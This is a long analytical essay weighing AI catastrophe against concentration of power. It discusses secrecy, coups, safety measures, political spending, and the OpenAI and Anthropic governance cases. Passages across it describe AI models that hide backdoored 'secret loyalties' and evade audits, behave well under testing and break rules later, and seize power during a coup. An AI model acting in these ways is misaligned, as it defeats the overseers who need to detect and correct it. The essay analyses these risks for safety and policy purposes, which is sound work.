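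The answer changes a lot with p. Suppose two people agree that a single project without safeguards would halve the chance of catastrophe, and both accept the values of q in the first two rows. An optimist who thinks the chance would fall from 8% to 4% should prefer one project only if s is below about 0.21. A pessimist who thinks it would fall from 50% to 25% should prefer one project even if tyranny is as bad as catastrophe. The two could therefore disagree about whether to have one project even if they agreed completely about politics and the value of freedom.

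The comparison also depends on how safe people would be from tyranny with many developers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves gradually and nobody stages a sudden takeover. As AI replaces people's work and thinking, it could weaken voting, consumer choice and other means of control. If competing companies could cause this as easily as a monopoly, the first row understates the danger. Raising its q from 0.05 to 0.15 would raise the break-even point from 0.54 to 0.95.

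The formula treats catastrophe and tyranny as separate, which they may not be. According to *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post introducing the 80,000 Hours guide, some people doubt that there is a meaningful difference between human and AI takeover. A dictator who relied on a misaligned AI might cause a tyranny first and a catastrophe later, and the formula would count only one of them.

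### Fast and slow progress

If AI improves slowly, both dangers are probably smaller, because developers, competitors, voters and courts have more time to react. If AI starts doing AI research and improves very quickly, careless developers have less time to notice their mistakes, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. 80,000 Hours adds that elections might come too rarely to have much influence, and that only people with the best AI might understand what was happening.

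Fast progress therefore raises both p and q, and doesn't by itself show whether to centralize. It depends on what the single project would do with its lead, as another set of invented numbers shows:

| Scenario | Many developers | One project | One project is better if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | p = 0.05, q = 0.02 | p = 0.03, q = 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fast progress, and the project uses its lead to be careful | p = 0.40, q = 0.15 | p = 0.25, q = 0.40 | 0.71 |
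| Fast progress, and the project keeps racing | p = 0.40, q = 0.15 | p = 0.35, q = 0.40 | 0.29 |

In the third row, merging Western companies provokes China to race harder, as Hadshar and Davidson fear. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the second row.

Researchers can measure some of what these judgements depend on, including how quickly AI is improving, how far apart the leading public models are, and how much AI research AI already does. With the companies' cooperation, researchers could also measure how far ahead the unreleased models are. But p and q are much harder to estimate, because nobody has lived with superintelligence or an automated army. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it, but they concede that neither has an agreed measure, and they don't offer a probability of extinction.

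More data might eventually bring people's estimates of p and q closer together. It would do less to resolve disagreement about s, because two people who expected the same tyranny could still disagree about whether living under it was better than not living at all.

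## Which measures reduce both dangers and which trade one for the other

People who disagree about whether tyranny is worse than extinction can still support a measure that makes both less likely. Some writers think there are enough such measures that nobody has to choose between the two dangers. Asawa and Gonzalez (2026), both academics, call the choice a false dichotomy in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*. They worry that the AI community is splitting into one camp that would leave AI to a few companies and another that would publish powerful models without adequate oversight.

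People who call the dilemma false may be making any of three claims:

- Both dangers have the same cause, so removing it would remove both.
- Secrecy and concentration themselves make an AI catastrophe more likely, so restricting AI to a few people defeats its own purpose.
- Some measures reduce both dangers.

### Whether both dangers have the same cause

Soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, Gideon Futerman tried to end a quarrel between people who worked on AI's existing harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who feared extinction. He argued that both kinds of harm come from a handful of companies that can impose risks on everyone else without their consent, and that both have the same remedy. In his view, AI can hurt people only if developers build it and give it power, and they could choose not to. He therefore thinks it matters little politically whether AI is a crude imitator of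 text or close to superintelligence. In either case, he wants a broad coalition to use regulation, competition law, lawsuits and public pressure to restrain the companies and slow or stop their research.

Futerman worked in solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. He says much smaller coalitions have held back that technology for at least a decade.

His diagnosis explains why a company can gamble with other people's lives, but dispersing power wouldn't necessarily stop companies from taking that risk. If a thousand small companies could each build frontier AI, none would dominate the others, but any of them might still build a misaligned system.

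People could also lose control to AI without power becoming concentrated. Suppose competing businesses hand their decisions to millions of AI agents, and governments do the same to keep up. Eventually people have no power, even though no single agent has much. Breaking up the largest companies might not prevent such a catastrophe.

### Whether secrecy makes a catastrophe more likely

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a new capability's first appearance inside a company and its announcement. He expects the first company with AGI to keep it secret for longer, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Secrecy would then make both dangers worse:

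1. Only a few dozen people have the job of making the AI safe and checking whether it is.
2. A similarly small group of executives and officials reads their reports and decides which warnings to ignore.
3. The company tells the president about the project and asks for help with security. If an employee later speaks out, the president sees a traitor.
4. If the AI is misaligned, the people in charge probably don't notice. If it is aligned, they have unprecedented power.

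Kokotajlo thinks undetected misalignment is the most likely result. He also doubts that leaders' good intentions would protect the public even if the AI were aligned. Leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear going on trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid it.

More reviewers would help detect misalignment. If each person who studies a model has an independent 1% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw, 30 people have a 26% chance of finding it and 300 have a 95% chance. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real reviewers tend to miss the same things. Somebody with authority would also still have to act on what they found.

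Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that China will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from Soviet spies. This comparison is less convincing for American AI companies, which probably don't spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the United States. If one of them announced a breakthrough, its domestic rivals might learn something from the announcement and speed up.

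The summer of 2026 provided some evidence that a model isn't safe just because few organisations have it. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, noted that within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. But Anton Leicht (2026), in *Locked Down*, cautions against using such incidents to argue for wide access. He argues that they happened at these organisations because few others yet had models that dangerous, and he expects less careful developers and criminals to do much more damage once they have them.

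Kokotajlo's argument is also mainly about secrecy, and a single project could publish its safety evidence while five competing companies all hid theirs. Concentration adds its own danger if someone tries to seize power. According to the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's coup report, plotters would have to trust their AI, because most of the people who could supervise it would oppose the plot. A misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to seize power for itself.

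### Six measures and what they do

Because coups and AI takeovers could happen in similar ways, Forethought expects many of the same precautions to work against both. One reader objected that a coup might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race. If rule by a person would destroy 10% of the future's value and rule by AI would destroy all of it, a coup that ruled out rule by AI would be an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. Another participant replied that a coup succeeds only if the AI obeys the plotters, which suggests that an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Most successful coups would therefore replace a future in which nobody took over. The participant conceded that some measures against coups could make an AI takeover more likely, so each measure needs its own assessment.

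Audits for hidden loyalties help with both dangers, because they may uncover concealed aims whether an executive put them there or training produced them by accident. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well an AI investigator can discover hidden behaviours in 56 language models that were trained to have them and not to confess. The investigator's success varied greatly with how the models were trained. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and models better trained against confession were harder to catch.

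The investigator did best with black-box tools, which examine a model only through its answers. But according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train models to have simple secret loyalties that black-box audits miss. Auditors may therefore also need the weights and training data, which companies are reluctant to share.

Whistleblower protection also helps with both, since an employee might report either an ignored safety warning or an executive's secret project. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) finds the present rules too narrow. The specific protections in California's frontier AI law cover only employees who work on catastrophic risks. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken the law. That matters because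 it would probably have been legal to release a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview without warning. Whistleblower protection does companies little harm, apart from some frivolous lawsuits and the risk of leaked trade secrets. It becomes less useful as AI replaces the employees who might notice a problem, and it works only if the official who receives a report isn't involved in what it describes.

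Companies could also publish the rules they train their models to follow, including whose orders come first if executives and the government disagree. Outsiders could then judge a model's behaviour against those rules. Winter and Bullock suggest banning officials from using AI that does badly on tests of whether it refuses illegal orders. This would mostly help against coups and do less about misalignment, because a model can follow the rules when it is being tested and break them later. Some commenters on Forethought's report worried that an AI with fixed values could make its designers' mistakes permanent, which is a reason to let people change the rules through a public procedure.

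Published rules for an AI model's behavior do little if the company keeps another version of the model that obeys any request. One commenter proposed that companies make such versions only for particular safety tests and delete them afterwards.

Securing model weights has a more mixed effect. Preventing theft reduces misuse and lets a company delay a dangerous release without a foreign government getting the model anyway. It also stops hackers from using the model to seize power, but it leaves the company's own leaders with exclusive access. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* emphasises another kind of security, which prevents anyone from secretly editing the weights, training data or training equipment. This kind reduces both dangers if it applies to executives too.

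Staged access would let a growing number of outside researchers study a model without giving them the weights. Once AI reached a certain level, Kokotajlo would have companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use. The companies would also publish what their best internal models could do and explain why they considered them safe. He thinks this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He concedes that it would help some bad actors learn things sooner, and that the same few people would still make the decisions.

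Asawa and Gonzalez object that access isn't impartial when companies choose the researchers, limit what they may study and can shut them out. They want new public-interest institutions with permanent funding from governments, industry and philanthropists. These would do frontier research as well as evaluations, and share knowledge in ways that fall between secrecy and open release. One of their precedents is the patent system, which gives inventors temporary protection in return for explaining their inventions. They acknowledge that leading AI companies began with similar aims and then needed investors' money. Permanent funding is meant to remove that need, but an institution funded partly by industry may hesitate to criticise its donors.

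Of the six measures, a ban on open weights most directly trades one danger for the other. It could delay misuse, since users can train the safeguards out of a published model, but it would leave people dependent on companies that can cut them off. Asawa and Gonzalez doubt that open models are enough of a counterweight to those companies, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Leicht suggests researching how to remove dangerous abilities from a model so that users can't easily train them back in. If that worked, governments would have much less reason for a ban.

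| Measure | AI catastrophe | Concentration of power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Reduces | Reduces | Skilled concealment, or too little access |
| Whistleblower protection | Reduces | Reduces | Needs human witnesses and an honest recipient |
| Published rules for model behaviour | Reduces slightly | Reduces | The model may not follow them |
| Weight security against theft | Reduces | Mixed | Insiders keep exclusive access |
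| Weight security against secret edits | Reduces | Reduces | Executives may exempt themselves |
| Staged access for researchers | Probably reduces | Reduces | Leaks, and companies' control over access |
| Ban on open weights | Reduces misuse for a time | Increases | Foreign developers may ignore it |

### Sharing the state's power over AI

Governments are likely to impose some restrictions that trade one danger for the other. Leicht expects the American state to take control of frontier AI step by step, because the security risks are real and every crisis gives officials a reason to act. The White House order that put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating frontier models also set up a nominally voluntary process that gives the government access to a model for up to four weeks before release. Leicht points out that officials who see a model early can hold it back without formally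 banning it, by testing it slowly. They might also keep control indefinitely by using the best AI to monitor everyone else's chips and development.

He would like security powers to be shared in three ways. Civilian agencies should work alongside the intelligence agencies, which will otherwise classify the evidence and argue that only they are qualified to judge it. Congress should pass at least a basic law soon, since laws written in a panic, such as the Patriot Act, tend to give the executive more power. And independent evaluators should become good enough at testing models that the government has little reason to do it all in secret. He also likes the idea of an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an accident but can't regulate anyone.

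Whether sharing power reduces both dangers depends on how the institutions make decisions. Suppose each of three bodies has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe one, perhaps to punish its developer. If their judgements are independent, the results are:

| Who can block a release | Dangerous model blocked | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 80% | 10% |
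| Any one of the three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Any two together | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| Only all three together | 51.2% | 0.1% |

Requiring two bodies to agree guards against both dangers better than relying on one. The advantage shrinks if the bodies make the same mistakes or take orders from the same person. Two agencies that both answer to the president may therefore be little better than one, so Congress and the outside evaluators are the more important parts of Leicht's plan.

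### Building capacity before imposing restrictions

Winter and Bullock want the government to build its ability to regulate AI before it decides how much regulation is necessary, an approach they call radical optionality. The government would collect information, test models, hire experts and help companies protect their secrets, but avoid heavy restrictions for now. They would spend almost any amount on this, because they think even a 5% chance of improving the outcome of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would justify the cost. Companies would have to do much less than the government. For example, a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months.

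Some people prefer rules that an agency can update, because a threshold written into law can quickly become outdated. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1.

Winter and Bullock mainly reject the supposed tradeoff between safety and innovation, but they also take concentrated power seriously. They left wider emergency powers out of their plan because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed them that the powers a president might need in a real emergency can also be used to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They prefer capacities that help a government protect people without equally helping it threaten them, such as skill at evaluating models.

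An agency that understands AI could also respond to a danger with a narrower order than one that is guessing. But its skill would be useful to a government with bad intentions, since tests that show which model is best at hacking also show which one to use. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to oversee the agencies, but White House oversight would not protect against a president who wants to misuse them. They also assume that officials will have time to impose restrictions once the danger is clear.

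### Why a tradeoff can remain

Even if a government adopts every measure that reduces both dangers, somebody still has to decide who may use a dangerous model. Suppose a company builds one that could help a novice make a pandemic pathogen. Auditors find no hidden loyalty, employees can speak freely, and several institutions share the power to block its release. Wider access would make an attack more likely, but restricting access would leave a smaller group with an ability that everyone else lacks.

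The measures reduce the danger of having either a single project or many developers, but a tradeoff remains. Even with lasting safeguards, the single project in the earlier expected-loss example had a lower risk of catastrophe and a higher risk of tyranny than having many developers.

A measure can also reduce both dangers up to a point and then start to trade one for the other. The first hundred outside researchers a company admits might find flaws and expose misconduct with little risk of misuse, but the next ten thousand would find fewer new flaws and include more people who might leak what they learned. Someone who mainly fears a pandemic will want to stop admitting researchers sooner than someone who mainly fears the company's power. Similarly, basic security precautions keep out thieves, but extreme secrecy also keeps out the people who could hold the company's leaders to account.

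## Whether AI safety advocates should seek power

Audits, whistleblower laws and staged access all need somebody to campaign for them. People who fear an AI catastrophe have therefore tried to gain influence by advising governments, funding election campaigns and founding AI companies. This puts them in a version of the centralization dilemma. They can't prevent much without influence, but the more they gain, the more everyone else must trust them and the more resistance they provoke.

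### Ngo's argument for cooperation

Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power", whatever its motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and trying to keep research and model weights from being released. He accepts that every group needs some power to get anything done, but he thinks the safety community seeks it more than most advocacy groups do, because its members judge actions by their results, feel an urgent responsibility to act, and come from a fairly narrow elite.

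His second claim is that the world defends itself against groups that seek power. Outsiders can't easily check a group's motives, and a selfish group would give the same public-spirited reasons as a sincere one. Outsiders therefore often judge a policy by who would gain power from it, even when the arguments for it are good. Ngo's examples of this resistance include criticism of companies that withhold models, attacks on billionaire philanthropy, and the growth of the open-source AI movement.

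Ngo's third claim is that seeking power will become more of a gamble. Money and contacts that advocates acquire early could bring them enormous influence if AI keeps growing in importance. But as more people realise this, advocates will have to compete with people who are extremely good at winning power struggles.

He recommends putting more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing mechanisms that stop anyone from becoming too powerful. He also recommends caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI, since competent people will probably start to worry as the evidence grows. He later added that advocates should stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" that things go well, because people who think that way try to control anyone who might spoil their plan. Resistance then makes them more worried, and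 they try to gain even more control.

### What his critics replied

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and several readers objected that his employer was trying to gain far more power than any advocacy group. One said that much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues. Another compared him to a tobacco company employee advising people who worry about smoking, and said the advice might be good but the employee should disclose the connection. Ngo added a disclosure and replied that AI companies do seek power, but that the public already expects this and distrusts them for it. His reply addresses the charge of hypocrisy better than it addresses the practical problem that advocates who hold back may leave more power to the companies.

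A second objection was that cooperation could mean supporting only the policies that big companies are comfortable with. One reader pointed out that environmentalists could hardly have avoided a backlash, because they wanted polluters to pay for their pollution. Ngo answered that advocates could still choose which fights to take on. He thought they should leave perhaps 20% of the scenarios they fear uncovered by a proposal, because covering those provokes disproportionate opposition. For example, someone who mainly fears AGI built by large companies or governments should largely ignore open models. Ngo believed that attacks on open models had helped turn a loose group of anonymous technology enthusiasts on Twitter into an organised political force. His critics thought those enthusiasts would have fought any serious regulation.

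Suppose a plan that would remove all of the danger has a 20% chance of becoming law, and a plan that would remove 80% of it has a 30% chance. The partial plan is the better choice, because it removes 24% of the danger on average and the complete plan removes 20%. This reasoning fails when leaving something out undoes the rest of the plan, as leaving China out of a global halt would.

Other readers thought that some ways of gaining influence don't provoke a backlash. Their example was someone going to a networking event to look for a job in housing policy, which nobody objects to. Ngo agreed that one event was fine, but said people would notice if that person took every chance to pitch themselves to the most powerful people they could find. He thought advocates who believed they could avoid the backlash by being cleverer were mostly fooling themselves. His own advice would leave advocates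 with less power, because favouring competence means trying less hard to get allies into office, and favouring legitimacy makes it harder to impose their ideas on people who disagree.

Another reader later reviewed the post and called it basically irrelevant to what advocates should do. They argued that once AI safety became a major political issue, American politics would polarise it no matter how cooperative its supporters were. Advocates need public attention to get laws passed, so they would have to accept some polarisation.

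### The case for seeking power

Those who want safety-minded people in power argue that somebody will control advanced AI, and that it matters whether that person understands the danger. One of Ngo's critics doubted that competent officials or a more widely respected safety movement would be enough. He thought people with a rare combination of qualities would need to hold power, though he also wanted limits on how they could later use it. Ngo suspected that such conclusions came partly from overestimating the danger and partly from a bias that makes seeking power look more effective than it is.

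The argument is stronger for AI companies. A careful company with one of the best models can study dangers that don't appear in weaker models, show rivals that precautions are affordable, and speak to legislators as an expert. If careful people refuse to build frontier AI, careless people will build it without them. The safety community remains divided over this. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate between those who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead.

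These arguments cover several kinds of power, which differ in how easily others can refuse or remove the people who hold them. A voter can ignore a campaigner, and shareholders or legislators can often remove someone from office. A company that owns technology others depend on is harder to restrain, and someone who can act without anybody's cooperation is the hardest.

### Persuading voters and politicians

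The 2026 US midterm elections were the first large test of persuasion backed by money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), wanted light national regulation that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its biggest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

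Supporters of regulation responded with a network called Public First. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts Anthropic's total at $40 million by November. She reports that safety groups and their populist allies, who want to make AI-industry money a political liability, spent $44.4 million through super PACs, while the industry side spent $27.9 million. Stan reports a slightly higher combined total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

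| Group | Main supporters | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors and the Brockmans | Lost its competitive races and won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic | Its Democrats won, and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaigners and donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

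The safety side's money may not have had much to do with its apparently excellent results. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. The pattern for Public First suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than Public First's support. The industry's record also depends on which races count as competitive. Gage counts three defeats, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers only the South Carolina Senate race competitive. Hashim thinks AI didn't decide most people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

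The June primary for New York's 12th District is better evidence, because both candidates were Democrats. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The advocates' views seem to have reached him anyway, which is closer to the kind of success Ngo recommends.

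The spending may still affect legislation by making politicians less afraid of the industry. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor, said in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) that he began donating because he feared a rich and ruthless group would frighten candidates into silence. After the election, Hashim expected Congress to pass a strong bill on frontier AI early in 2027, possibly with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump would still have to sign it.

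Ngo's warning about resistance proved right, though it applied to both sides. The safety groups raised money in response to Leading the Future's, and Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The safety groups drew opposition too. Some Democrats complained that Guardrails Alliance was helping Republicans by opposing members of their party, and Trump's allies began attacking Anthropic and the safety advocates associated with it. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) places Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders, whatever their views on regulation, in the same small group of corporate mega-donors, which had together given more than $180 million to political organisations before the midterms.

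Persuasion is easiest to defend when the audience knows who is paying for it. Anthropic disclosed its gift, but the law doesn't require Public First Action to name its donors. By the end of June, the group said it had raised $80 million, though Anthropic had given only $20 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Publishing the other donors' names would have been an easy way to earn trust. A company can also support rules that would cost it more than they would cost its smaller rivals, which makes it harder to argue that it is buying protection from competition.

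### Holding office at OpenAI

OpenAI's board showed that formal power can be of little use without support. The nonprofit board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details.

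More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in firing Altman. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Within five days the company announced that Altman would return. Of the directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

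It isn't clear that this dispute was about safety, though some people see it as proof that safety advocates overreached. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the decision came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that the directors couldn't supervise Altman because he had withheld information from them and misrepresented events. If she is right, the board was trying to check concentrated power, which is what it existed to do.

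The episode supports Ngo's advice more than his warning about advocates who seek power. The directors already had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they hadn't persuaded the employees and investors whose cooperation they needed. An independent inquiry before the decision, and as full an explanation as the law allowed, might have won some of them over. The episode also shows that employees don't always restrain a company as safety advocates hope. In 2023 OpenAI's staff protected their chief executive from the board, but in 2026 they helped stop its president from funding opponents of regulation.

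Employees without such numbers remain vulnerable. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026, one of whom believed the dismissal was "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI".

Giving an official power over AI is easier to defend if the term is fixed, the official must explain decisions in writing, and someone else can review them. These limits would slow the official down, but they would also give people a reason to accept an unpopular decision.

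### Owning the technology at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They expected powerful AI to arrive whether or not they built it, and believed that serious safety research needed access to the largest models. Selling those models would pay for the research. They also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would copy Anthropic's precautions to avoid looking irresponsible.

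Some evidence suggests that this worked. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. Governments and outside researchers were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Anthropic also supported California's SB 53, and in 2026 it let in METR's evaluators a month before OpenAI announced its narrower agreements.

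Anthropic's early restraint also illustrates why its founders thought abstaining would achieve little. The company had trained a version of Claude by spring 2022 but didn't release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started the race anyway.

But a careful company at the frontier also speeds up AI progress. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's research. Then, while it was ahead, Anthropic called for everyone to slow down, which made its critics suspicious. Its refusal of the Pentagon's demands is better evidence that it means what it says, because refusing hurt the company.

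The founders' bet depends partly on how rivals respond to the new company, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless developer builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. A new, careful company has a one-in-four chance of being first. If its rivals behave as before, its arrival reduces the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if the extra competition makes them hurry and raises their risk above about 23.3%, the world would have been safer without the new company. If its example makes them more careful, the benefit is larger than 2.5 percentage points. Nobody knows which effect Anthropic has had, so we can't judge from its safety record alone whether founding it was a good idea.

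Safety advocates who own the technology need stronger limits than those who only campaign, because customers and governments can come to depend on the owner. In 2023 Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and were to gain the power to choose most of its directors. Under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's experience suggests that even trustees who can appoint directors can't make employees or investors follow them.

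Limits that outsiders enforce would be more convincing, so a company that wants to be trusted with frontier AI could campaign for a law that guarantees evaluators access. It could also promise not to use its unreleased models to influence elections, and let the evaluators check that it keeps the promise. This promise matters more if the company also funds political campaigns, because it might otherwise use its technical power to gain political power, or the reverse.

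### Acting without anyone's permission

Advocates who act alone deserve the least trust, especially if they plan a pivotal act such as destroying every rival's chips. Ngo's readers argued about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had discussed such acts. Some defended it by saying that stopping dangerous AI projects is very different from replacing governments, and that asking a government to stop them doesn't give the person asking much more power. Ngo thought the first distinction would do little to reduce resistance. Others would still see a private group trying to become stronger than every state, with only its promise that it would go no further.

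The second distinction is more useful, because a government can refuse a request. Advocates who ask for an emergency power to shut down AI projects are still trying to persuade somebody, and they can also ask for limits on that power. A legislature could define the emergency in advance, give the power to officials who don't build AI, make it expire after a few weeks, and let a court review each use.

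Unilateral restraint is much easier to justify than unilateral force. A researcher can resign, and a company can delay training its next model, without taking away anyone else's choices. Withholding a finished model is harder to justify, because the company keeps an ability it denies to others. The company can reduce this advantage by not using the model to build the next one, but that is a much greater sacrifice than forgoing sales.
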